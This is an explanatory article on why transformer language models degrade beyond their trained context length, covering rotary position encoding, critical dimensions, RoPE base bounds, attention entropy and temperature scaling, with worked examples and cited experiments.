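# What happens to a transformer's hidden states beyond its trained context length

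## Hidden states, rotary position encodings and the trained context length

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most such models are transformers, the neural network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Developers train a model on texts up to a maximum length, called its trained context length, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The model can run on longer texts, because none of its learned weights depends on the number of tokens, but its predictions usually get worse, sometimes until they are useless. The vectors it computes for each token also change, and researchers have several explanations of which change makes the predictions worse. The answer also matters for interpretability, the study of what those vectors represent, because researchers often fit interpretability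 tools on short texts.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

The network starts by replacing each token with a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, write this as two sums. For token $t$ and layer $l$, leaving out the normalisation steps:

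$$\tilde h_{l,t} = h_{l-1,t} + \mathrm{Attention}(h_{l-1,1},\dots,h_{l-1,t}), \qquad h_{l,t} = \tilde h_{l,t} + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\tilde h_{l,t})$$

The vector $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so anything unusual that an attention block adds remains in the input to every later layer until one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a linear map and a normalisation turn the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

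An attention block runs several heads side by side (eight in the original design, with 64 coordinates each). In every head, learned matrices turn each token's hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. For a query at position $m$:

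$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp(q_m \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(q_m \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n=1}^{m} a_{m,n}\, v_n$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because the variance of the dot product of two random vectors grows with $d$, and large scores push softmax towards putting all its weight on one token.

Both sums stop at $m$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The first 2,048 hidden states of a long text are therefore exactly what they would be if the text ended there, provided the model's settings stay the same for the longer input. For a model with a trained length of 2,048, the problems with longer texts therefore occur at the tokens after that point. The softmax at position 8,000 divides its weight among 8,000 tokens, but during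 training it never divided it among more than 2,048.

These formulas don't depend on word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would not change a single attention layer's output for the last one. In *Length Extrapolation of Transformers*, a survey of the field, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the position encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence, as the central matter in handling longer inputs. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding, partly because it "may allow the model to extrapolate" to lengths beyond those in training. Some transformers have no explicit position encoding (NoPE). They can still infer position from the causal mask, because the first token attends only to itself while the fifth mixes five values, so the mixtures differ by position.

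### How rotary position encoding works

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed the rotary position encoding, or RoPE. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. RoPE adds nothing to the embeddings. It splits each query and each key into $d/2$ pairs of coordinates and turns every pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $m$, rotary pair $j$ turns by

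$$m\,\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \mathrm{base}^{-2j/d}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, d/2-1.$$

The default base is 10,000. *Beyond Real* (2025) numbers the pairs from 0, while Zhao and colleagues number them from 1 and adjust the exponent to match.

The point of the rotation is that absolute positions cancel. Write $R_m$ for the matrix that turns a pair by $m\theta$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, and rotations in a plane add up, so $R_m^\top R_n = R_{n-m}$. The contribution of one pair to the attention score, before the division by $\sqrt d$, is then

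$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n\, k = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k = |q|\,|k| \cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\theta\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two pairs before any rotation. Only the distance $m-n$ remains. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a tutorial by an open research group, derives the same result in the other direction. It starts from the demand that the product depend on relative position alone, treats each pair as one complex number, and arrives at an angle that must grow by equal steps from one position to the next.

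Take one pair that turns 30 degrees per token, with the query and the key both equal to (1, 0) before rotation.

- The query stands at position 5 and the key at position 3. The query turns by 150 degrees to (−0.87, 0.5) and the key by 90 degrees to (0, 1). Their product is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees.
- Both tokens move 100 places along the text. The query lands on (0, −1) and the key on (−0.87, −0.5). The product is again 0.5.
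- The query goes back to position 5 and the key to position 2. The distance is now three, the angle between them 90 degrees, and the product 0.

A real head does this with many pairs of coordinates, each turning at a different speed, and adds up the results. In a head with 64 coordinates and a base of 10,000, pair 0 turns one radian per token and comes full circle after about six tokens, while pair 31 takes about 47,000. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) therefore describes the fast, low-index pairs as separating neighbouring tokens and the slow, high-index pairs as carrying long-range position.

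RoPE rotates queries and keys without changing their lengths, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and leaves the values alone. So the rotary angle affects the residual stream only indirectly, by changing the attention scores and therefore the weights that determine which mixture of values goes into the hidden state. The claim that "the activations go out of distribution", meaning that they become unlike those in training, is therefore ambiguous. It can refer to the angle, the attention weights or the hidden state, and one can change a lot while another barely changes.

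Su and colleagues listed "the flexibility of sequence length" among RoPE's valuable properties. This is right in the sense that the formula gives an angle for every position, but only experiments can show whether weights trained on distances up to 2,047 produce sensible results at a distance of 3,000.

### Concept directions, probes and steering vectors

Hidden states encode concepts as well as position. Researchers often find that a concept such as truth or sentiment varies along one direction, called a concept direction. The simplest way to find one is to take the difference of class means. For truth, researchers run a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones through the model, record the hidden state of each statement's last token at one layer, and subtract the mean of the false group from the mean of the true group, which gives $v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.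 A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts the concept from a hidden state $h$. A probe using this $v$ computes $v \cdot h$ and classifies the statement as true if the result lies above the midpoint between the two groups' mean values of $v \cdot h$. The same $v$ can also be used as a steering vector. Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden states, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, pushes the model's text towards the concept.

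The probe's threshold and the coefficient $\alpha$ are both set using the texts that supplied the averages. Suppose every hidden state far into a long text shifted by the same vector $\delta$. The probe's reading would then move by $v \cdot \delta$ for true and false statements alike, so the old threshold would be wrong even if $v$ still separated the two groups perfectly. If the hidden states instead grew in norm, the same $\alpha$ would have a smaller effect relative to their size. This algebra gives no reason to think that such changes occur or are large.

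### Three ways of going past the trained length

"Beyond the context window" can refer to several procedures with quite different effects on hidden states. Direct extrapolation runs the unchanged model past its trained context length. RoPE scaling without training keeps the weights but changes the rotary frequencies or the position indices, so that a longer input produces angles that already occurred in training. One such method, dynamic NTK, raises the RoPE base as the input grows. Context-extension training continues training the weights on longer texts, usually after RoPE scaling.

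After context-extension training, a model's trained context length is the extended length. If developers train a model at 4,096 tokens and then extend it to 131,072, a 100,000-token input is within the finished model's trained context length, though it would have been extrapolation for the earlier version. Some papers use the same name for both versions, which makes this easy to miss.

A fourth case is a long input that fits within the trained length. A model may well overlook a fact in the middle of such an input, for example a 50,000-token document. The input's rotary angles and token counts all lie within the range that training covered, though perhaps thinly, so this weakness needs an explanation other than failed extrapolation.

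### What the failure looks like

Researchers usually measure the damage in perplexity, where lower is better. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. In one of EleutherAI's comparisons, a loss of 2.759 corresponds to a perplexity of 15.78, about the uncertainty of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

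*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) was the first proper test in language modelling of Vaswani and colleagues' hope that transformers could handle inputs longer than those seen in training. Press and colleagues defined extrapolation as a model's ability to keep performing well as its input grows past the number of tokens on which it was trained. They trained versions of one 16-layer model on Wikipedia text, changing only the position method and the training length, and then tested them on longer and longer inputs. The versions in the table had a trained length of 1,024 tokens. ALiBi, their own method, drops position embeddings and instead subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens.

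| Perplexity at input length | 1,024 | 1,124 | 2,024 | 4,024 | 16,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 19.34 | 19.26 | 51.09 | 144.00 | 453.32 |
| Rotary | 19.33 | 19.18 | 31.17 | 44.30 | 106.99 |
| ALiBi | 18.66 | 18.46 | 18.05 | 17.95 | 17.98 |

The rotary model improved slightly with the first hundred extra tokens and then got steadily worse. The averages understate how bad the later predictions are. Because of the causal mask, the extra tokens don't affect the first 1,024 predictions in a 2,024-token input. If those predictions kept their perplexity of 19.33, the remaining 1,000 must have had a perplexity of about 51 for the overall figure to be 31.17.

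Press and colleagues concluded that the position method causes the failure, because replacing it removed the failure. But ALiBi's flat row does not by itself show that the model makes good use of text thousands of tokens back. In their own analysis, most of ALiBi's gain on longer inputs came from having fewer predictions with almost no preceding text.

The collapse can be far steeper in a larger rotary model. Dong and colleagues took TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on a further 50 billion tokens at a context length of 2,048. On PG-19, a collection of books, its perplexity was 10.17 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, 6,000 and 8,000. This means the model gave the right next token a probability of about one in ten (as a geometric mean) at 2,048 tokens, and less than one in a thousand at the longer lengths. The two experiments differ in model size,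 training data and scoring method, so it is hard to say why one model declined gently and the other steeply.

When Dong and colleagues applied dynamic NTK to the same model without further training, its perplexity at 4,096 tokens was 10.45, which points towards the rotary angles rather than the weights as the cause. Position encodings clearly matter, but removing them does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues also trained a NoPE variant, which has no rotary angles, and its perplexity rose from 11.92 to over 1,000 across the same doubling of length. Their ALiBi variant also did badly past 2,048 tokens, contrary to what Press and colleagues' table suggests. This may be because Dong and colleagues retrained an existing checkpoint, whereas Press and colleagues trained with ALiBi from the start.

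### Four accounts of the cause

One explanation for the failure is that, at distances beyond the trained length, the slower rotary pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, which makes the attention scores wrong. A second is that softmax divides a fixed total weight among more tokens, so attention entropy (a measure of how widely the weights spread) rises and the relevant tokens get too little weight. A third is that attention sinks stop working at long range. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, that carry little meaning but normally absorb much of the attention. A fourth is that the positional part of the hidden states, which depends on where a token is rather than what the text is about, drifts to values that later layers never received in training.

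These accounts are compatible. Rotary angles affect the attention scores, which determine both the spread of attention and the strength of the sinks. Attention then updates the hidden states, from which the next layer computes its queries and keys. Experiments often change several of these quantities at once. Dong and colleagues trained another rotary variant, in which each token can attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and its perplexity stayed stable on inputs of 8,192 tokens. The window keeps the rotary angles within their trained range, but it also caps the number of tokens that share the attention. The positional part of the hidden states stayed stable too, so the result is consistent with any of the three explanations.

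## The view that rotary angles leave their trained range

Fast rotary pairs complete many turns within the trained context length, so larger distances only produce angles that training already covered. Slow pairs don't complete even one turn, so larger distances can rotate them to angles that never occurred in training. On this account, the learned weights give unreliable attention scores at those angles, which causes attention to mix the wrong values into the hidden states.

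### Which pairs never complete a turn

Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, makes a convenient example, and several of the experiments below use it. Its heads have 128 coordinates each, which makes 64 rotary pairs. Its base is 10,000 and its trained length 4,096 tokens. The number of tokens that pair $j$ needs for a full turn is

$$T_j = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_j} = 2\pi \cdot 10{,}000^{\,j/64}.$$

Setting $T_j$ equal to 4,096 gives $j \approx 45.03$. Pairs 0 to 45 therefore complete at least one turn in training, and the other 18 do not.

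| Rotary pair | Tokens per full turn | Turn over 4,096 tokens | Turn over 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 full turns | 1,304 full turns |
| 45 | 4,080 | just over one full turn | just over two full turns |
| 46 | 4,712 | 313° | 626° |
| 55 | 17,206 | 86° | 171° |
| 63 | 54,410 | 27° | 54° |

During training, pair 46 misses only the last 47 degrees of the circle, so doubling the input length adds few new angles for it. For pairs 50 to 63, every distance between 4,096 and 8,192 gives a new angle. If the query and key in the slowest pair point the same way before rotation, the pair's contribution to the score is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them after rotation. That cosine stays between 1 and 0.89 during training but is 0.58 at a distance of 8,192, and training never corrected how the weights behave at that value.

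*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) calls the boundary the critical dimension, $d_{\text{extra}}$. It is the number of coordinates whose pairs complete a turn in training. It is calculated by finding the $j$ at which $T_j$ equals the trained length, rounding up to a whole number of pairs, and doubling the result, because each pair has two coordinates. For Llama 2, $j$ is 45.03, which rounds up to 46 pairs, or 92 of the 128 coordinates. The remaining 36 coordinates are the 18 slow pairs.

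*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) says that a model with 64 coordinates per head, a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 32,000 tokens has "at least five" frequencies that do not complete a turn within that length. The same arithmetic, using the paper's own formula, gives two. Pair 29 needs about 26,500 tokens for a turn, pair 30 about 35,300 and pair 31 about 47,100. The paper's argument only needs some such frequencies to exist, so the error hardly weakens it, but the correction shows that the number of problem pairs shrinks quickly as the trained length grows.

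### How new angles could disturb the attention scores

In *LM-Infinite*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran Llama 2 on academic papers of up to 8,000 tokens and recorded the largest attention score in each head. Past 4,000 tokens, these maxima rose well above their earlier values. Han and colleagues also prove a theorem about relative position encodings in general. Informally, the scores must grow without limit if the encoding is to keep distinguishing new distances as the text gets longer.

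The theorem may not explain the measurement, because rotation leaves the lengths of queries and keys unchanged, so a rotary score can never exceed the product of those lengths at any distance. The theorem seems more useful as a limit on how many distances a head with bounded scores can distinguish.

Scores can still rise a lot without reaching that ceiling, because contributions that cancelled in training may stop cancelling. In a hypothetical head, pair 63 contributes $10\cos(m\theta_{63})$ to the score at distance $m$ and pair 60 contributes $-10\cos(m\theta_{60})$. Their sum is at most about 1.4 at distances up to 4,096, but it reaches 4.7 at 8,192. Softmax exponentiates the score, so the token's weight relative to a token with a score of zero rises from about 4 to about 110. Real heads have 64 pairs that can cancel in many ways, but the example shows how a modest change of angle could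 produce a large change in attention.

Liu and colleagues traced the problem in real models to the slowly rotating coordinates. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with larger bases and split the attention scores into the contributions of the first 92 coordinates and the last 36. As distance grew, the contribution of the first 92 stayed fairly steady, while that of the last 36 varied widely. Perplexity rose sharply once the text was long enough to take those 36 coordinates past their trained angles.

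Liu and colleagues then capped the position index at 4,096 for the 36 coordinates alone. This made the scores much steadier, apart from an outlier in one head, and the model handled longer inputs better. They also deleted the 36 coordinates from every query and key and fine-tuned the trimmed model. It could go beyond 20,000 tokens, well past an intact model with the same fine-tuning. These tests are stronger evidence than the correlation, because the capped model differed from the original only in the angles of the slow pairs. However, they measured scores and perplexity, not hidden states. Changed attention weights must change the hidden states to some degree, but the tests don't show by how much.

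The account also explains the otherwise odd result that lowering the base helps on longer inputs. A lower base makes the slow pairs turn faster, so more of them complete a turn in training. At a trained length of 4,096, the slowest pair covers a quarter turn when the base is 2,608, a half turn at 1,304 and a full turn at 652. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at its original length with a series of bases, perplexity on longer inputs barely improved as the base fell from 10,000 to 8,000, improved moderately down to 2,608, and improved faster below that.

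Raising the base helps for the opposite reason. It slows every pair except pair 0, so that a long text produces smaller angles. This works until the slow pairs reach the end of their trained range again, which for a new base $\beta$ happens at about

$$T_{\text{extra}} = 2\pi\,\beta^{\,d_{\text{extra}}/d}.$$

For Llama 2 with a base of 1,000,000, the formula gives about 129,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that such predictions closely matched the lengths at which their fine-tuned models broke down. The review *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) cautions against treating the formula as a hard limit for other models.

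### What heads use fast and slow pairs for

This matters mainly if attention heads use the slow pairs. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses its 128 pairs per head. A pair's contribution to the attention score cannot exceed the product of the lengths of its query and key parts, so they averaged those lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slowest pairs had the largest average lengths in every layer. The first and last layers also made some use of the fastest pairs.

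Two heads in the first layer stood out for relying on fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous one, whatever the tokens are. Fast pairs suit this because their product drops sharply when the distance changes by one. Barbero and colleagues argue that slow pairs match tokens by meaning, since a rotation of a fraction of a degree per token hardly disturbs the match between a query and a key. The evidence for this claim is weaker. The lengths give only an upper bound on each pair's influence, and ten quotations are a small sample, although Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent results.

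If Barbero and colleagues are right, the pairs that leave their trained range are the ones used to find relevant content far back in the text, which would considerably strengthen the account. But they explain the trouble with long texts differently. They prove that a head with a single rotary pair cannot keep its attention on a target token at every distance once the text is long enough, because the rotation eventually turns the query and key out of alignment, even if every angle occurred in training. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns in 128,000 tokens, and they think this is why the developers of Llama 3 raised the base to 500,000.

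A large angle could cause problems because the weights weren't trained on it, or because it disrupts the match between query and key. Training on longer texts could fix the first problem but not the second. Barbero and colleagues tested their view of what slow pairs are for by training 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. This supports their view, but they trained and tested at 8,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the change helps beyond the trained length.

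### Some pairs matter more than others

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation*, tested groups of neighbouring frequencies separately. They gave Llama 3 8B, which has a trained length of 8,192 tokens, inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and asked it to find a planted sentence (the needle-in-a-haystack test). They compressed the distances so that no pair turned further than it would over half the trained length. Then they raised the maximum distance for one group at a time from 1,000 to 128,000, keeping the other groups compressed.

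Retrieval kept working when the fastest and slowest groups received distances far outside the trained range, but it collapsed as soon as the distances in the middle groups exceeded the trained length.

The slowest pairs' tolerance conflicts with the simplest version of the account, in which any unseen angle does damage. These pairs may be tolerant because their angles stay small. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, pairs 35 to 63 never complete a turn in 8,192 tokens. The slowest turns about 1 degree in training and only 18 degrees over 131,072 tokens. Most of those angles are new, but the cosine only falls to 0.95. Pair 45 turns 46 degrees in training and more than two full circles at the longer length, so it passes through every angle it missed in training. The damage seems to depend on how far the angle moves the score from its trained values, which the critical dimension does not capture.

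Lu and colleagues then asked how many pairs need correcting. In each head, they ranked the 64 pairs by the product of query and key lengths and compressed distances only for the top-ranked pairs. Correcting 32 pairs was enough to restore retrieval at 128,000 tokens, and correcting 48 worked slightly better than correcting all 64. When they started from the bottom of the ranking, performance did not recover until they corrected every pair. This is good evidence that extrapolation depends on particular pairs, though half to three-quarters of the pairs in each head needed the correction.

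The full method gives each group its own best distance limit and corrects the top 48 pairs. On a harder test with four planted sentences, it raised Llama 3 8B's score at 128,000 tokens from 0 to 92.5 percent. On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, it raised the average from 0 to 56. The weights and the number of tokens stayed the same. Since changing only the angles recovers this much, the length of the input seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to retrieval.

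### Angles in range without long-range retrieval

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* that keeping every angle within its trained range does not solve the problem, so unseen angles cannot be the only cause. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32,000-token texts with a base of 500, which is low enough for every pair to complete a turn. Perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model could not retrieve information from a text of 1,000 tokens, which the original model does easily.

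Their explanation starts from what a head has to do to find relevant text. A key that resembles the query should score higher than a random key, at any distance. Suppose the coordinates of the query $q$ are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $k^*$ be a similar key, equal to $q$ plus some noise with mean zero, and let $k$ be a random key from the same distribution as $q$. In the product of $q$ with a rotated copy of itself the sine terms cancel, which leaves one cosine per pair. The average advantage of the similar key at distance $m$ is then

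$$\mathbb{E}[q^\top R_m k^*] - \mathbb{E}[q^\top R_m k] = 2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(m\theta_i).$$

At distance zero every cosine is 1, so similar tokens have their largest advantage over random ones. As the distance grows, more pairs turn far enough for their cosines to oscillate or go negative. Once the sum of the cosines is negative, random tokens score higher on average than similar ones. Men and colleagues compute the smallest base that keeps the sum at or above zero for every distance up to the intended context length. This base is about 27,000 for a context of 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 tokens and 7.8 million for 128,000 tokens.

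They checked the bound by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 32,000-token texts with many different bases. Perplexity hardly differed across the bases, but accuracy on the Long-eval retrieval test dropped markedly for those below the bound. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. Next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby text, so a model that has effectively stopped using distant text can keep its perplexity low. This is also a reason to be cautious about Liu and colleagues' results with small bases, which rest largely on perplexity.

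A more direct comparison is between two scaling schemes that extend Llama 2 from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens while keeping every angle within the trained range. One uses a base of 5 million throughout. The other slows the slowest pairs by a factor of eight and the faster ones by less. After training at 32,000 tokens, Long-eval accuracy at 30,000 tokens was 0.27 with the large base and zero with the other scheme. The sum of cosines stayed non-negative with the large base but fell below zero with the other scheme at what appears to be 2,554 distances (the table's heading reverses the inequality, but the discussion treats these as violations).

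The problem can even occur within the trained length. Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token texts with a base of 100. With that base, every pair completes a full rotation within 628 tokens, so training covers all the angles several times. The trained model could retrieve only from roughly the last 500 tokens.

The exact bound is less certain than the experimental results. It assumes that all coordinates of a query are independent and have equal variance, but Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma concentrates its queries and keys on particular frequencies. A head that puts most of its weight on slowly rotating pairs can keep scoring similar keys above others at much longer distances than the plain sum of cosines suggests. Llama 2's base of 10,000 is below the bound for its trained length of 4,096, yet its chat version scored 97.6 percent on retrieval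 at that length in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

Men and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't strict, and expect stacked layers to loosen it by passing information along in several steps. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) also derives a minimum base, but argues that it depends on depth as well as length because the loss of alignment accumulates from layer to layer. More layers would then make the problem worse, so the role of depth remains unsettled.

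All of these results are compatible with the angle account. A model with a base of 500 or 100 performs badly because its pairs rotate too fast to match distant tokens. This shows that covering the angles in training isn't sufficient for retrieval, but not that uncovered angles are harmless, which is the question when someone runs an unchanged model past its trained length. Men and colleagues suspect that a model needs both angles within the trained range and a large enough base.

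### Failure without rotary angles

This view has more trouble explaining why models without rotary angles also fail beyond their trained length. One example is the NoPE variant that Dong and colleagues trained. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes another NoPE model, with 1.1 billion parameters, that performed about as well as a rotary one up to its trained length of 2,048 tokens and also failed beyond it. Han and colleagues found the same failure in MPT-7B, which uses ALiBi's distance penalties. Its perplexity on academic papers rose from 5.5 at 2,000 tokens to about 1,100 at 8,000.

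Defenders of this view can explain MPT-7B more easily than NoPE. MPT-7B's penalties also go beyond their trained range on longer texts, so its failure fits a broader version of the view, in which unseen distances cause the damage and rotary angles are one instance. NoPE has no such angles or penalties, but defenders can point out that it often fails less badly. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* found smaller errors past the trained length with NoPE than with RoPE, and *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that small NoPE models trained on reasoning-like tasks handled longer inputs better than models with any explicit encoding. In Gelberg and colleagues' tests at twice the trained length, an unmodified rotary model scored zero on three retrieval tasks, while a NoPE model scored 9, 36 and 21 percent.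 On this reading, rotary angles cause much of the damage and something else causes the rest. But Dong and colleagues' NoPE variant failed badly, so the other cause can do severe damage by itself.

LM-Infinite, the remedy from Han and colleagues, helps to separate the causes. It changes two things in an existing model without retraining it. A mask lets each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, up to the trained length. A cap sets every distance above the trained length to that length. With both changes, Llama 2 had a perplexity of 3.3 on academic papers at 8,000 tokens, compared with a perplexity of about 8,500 for the unmodified model.

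They then tried each part alone on the original LLaMA, which has a trained length of 2,048. With only the mask, the loss still exploded immediately past the trained length, even though the only tokens at unseen distances were the handful at the start. This is the clearest sign that unseen distances can cause a sudden collapse without more tokens to attend to, although the start of a text is special and the same few tokens might matter less elsewhere. With only the ceiling, no distance was new, but each token could still attend to everything before it, and the loss kept climbing as the text got longer.

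## The view that attention spreads too thinly over long inputs

When Han and colleagues capped every distance between tokens in the original LLaMA, no rotary angle was new to the model, yet its loss still rose as the text got longer. The number of tokens sharing softmax's fixed total weight also kept growing. On this view, the tokens that matter end up with too little of that weight, and what attention adds to the hidden state drifts towards an average over the whole text.

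### Why attention entropy grows

For one query's weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$, attention entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \ln a_i.$$

The entropy $H$ of a head's attention weights is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens get equal weight. The quantity $e^H$ is easier to picture, since a head that splits its attention equally among 500 tokens has $e^H = 500$.

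Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that softmax entropy approaches its maximum, in the sense that $H/\ln n$ tends to 1, if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds. Let every score lie between $m$ and $M$, and let $\Delta = M - m$. Softmax may first divide the scores by a temperature $\theta$, which is 1 in ordinary attention, and a higher temperature makes the weights more equal. Each token's term $e^{z_i/\theta}$ then lies between $e^{m/\theta}$ and $e^{M/\theta}$, and the sum of all $n$ terms lies between $n$ times those values. Dividing one by the other gives

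$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\Delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\Delta/\theta}.$$

So no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of an equal share of attention. Entropy is the weighted average of $-\ln a_i$. By the upper bound, $-\ln a_i$ is at least $\ln n - \Delta/\theta$ for every token, so the entropy is too. Since $\Delta/\theta$ stays fixed while $\ln n$ grows, the ratio of entropy to $\ln n$ tends to 1.

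The assumption of bounded scores is mild because transformers normalise hidden states before computing queries and keys, which limits the length of those vectors. But the theorem describes a limit that may only be approached with much longer inputs. If scores range over 10 units, the bound at 131,072 tokens only guarantees an entropy of 1.8, equivalent to an equal split among six tokens. A head could therefore stay well focused at any length in current use, provided its scores separate relevant tokens from the rest by a wide enough margin.

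### One relevant token among many

Suppose a head is looking for one token, whose score is 10 above all the others, and the others have equal scores. With $n$ tokens in view, the relevant one gets a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}.$$

| Tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Attention entropy | Entropy as a share of $\ln n$ | Gap needed to keep a weight of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
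| 4,096 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 21% | 10.0 |
| 32,768 | 0.40 | 6.9 | 66% | 12.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.14 | 10.5 | 89% | 13.5 |

The relevant token receives about 22,000 times as much attention weight as any single irrelevant token. When the input contains 22,000 irrelevant tokens, they together receive about half the weight. At 131,072 tokens, 86 percent of the head's output is an average of the irrelevant tokens' values.

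The last column shows that a fairly small change would prevent this. The text gets 32 times longer, but the gap only has to grow by $\ln 32$, or about 3.5. Vasylenko and colleagues give the general condition. To keep a share $c$ of the weight on $k$ equally relevant tokens, softmax needs

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \theta\,\Big[\ln\big(n/k - 1\big) + \ln\frac{c}{1-c}\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the relevant tokens and the rest. Real competitors don't all have the same score. A longer text is also likelier to contain near matches, which take far more weight than the equal competitors in the example.

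### How fast the temperature should fall

The obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. This factor is the inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/\theta$. In the example, a factor of 1.35 at 131,072 tokens would bring the weight back to 0.84.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the factor should grow. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) sorts the existing proposals by their power of $\log n$. Analyses that assume normally distributed scores give $\sqrt{\log n}$. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax and the Qwen models use $\log n$. YaRN, a RoPE scaling method, adjusts both queries and keys, which amounts to $(\log n)^2$.

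If the head in the example keeps its ordinary temperature at 4,096 tokens and follows one of these laws from there to 131,072, its scores grow by a factor of 1.19, 1.42 or 2.01, depending on the law. The relevant token then gets a weight of 0.53, 0.92 or more than 0.999, respectively. The last weight would suit a head that has to select a single token, but it would prevent a head from averaging over many.

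Hayase and Karakida argue that no single law is correct, because the right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest one. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score lies within $t$ of the maximum, including the top token itself. A token at a gap of $t$ has $e^{-\beta t}$ times the weight of the top token, so the competitors can outweigh it if $N(t)$ grows faster than $e^{\beta t}$. The critical inverse temperature is the smallest value that prevents this at every gap:

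$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

They prove that if $\beta$ becomes negligible compared with $\Lambda$ as the text grows, the weights of the top two tokens become indistinguishable. If $\beta$ instead grows without limit relative to $\Lambda$, a single token receives all the weight. In the example, $N(t)$ jumps from 1 to $n$ at a gap of 10, so $\Lambda = (\ln n)/10$, which is 0.83 at 4,096 tokens and 1.04 at 32,768. Ordinary attention has $\beta = 1$, which is above this critical value at the shorter length and below it at the longer one. This matches the table, where the relevant token's share of the weight falls from more than half to less than half.

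Each of the three laws then follows from an assumption about the gap. If all competitors sit at the same gap $\Delta$ below the top, $\Lambda = (\ln n)/\Delta$, and the result depends on how $\Delta$ changes with length:

- A constant gap gives $\log n$.
- A gap that widens like $\sqrt{\log n}$ gives $\sqrt{\log n}$. Normally distributed scores behave roughly like this, because the highest of many random draws moves further from the average as the number of draws grows.
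- A gap that narrows like $1/\log n$ gives $(\log n)^2$. This would happen if longer texts contained ever closer competitors.

They also found that the power of $\log n$ differed between models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a trained length of 8,192 tokens, on books and scientific papers at 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, enlarging the RoPE base to suit each length. They multiplied the scores by $\log n/\log 8{,}192$ raised to various powers, and perplexity was lowest for powers between 2 and 2.5. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model on 1,024-token texts and let it learn a separate inverse temperature for every position. The learned values grew roughly as $\log n$ raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.5.

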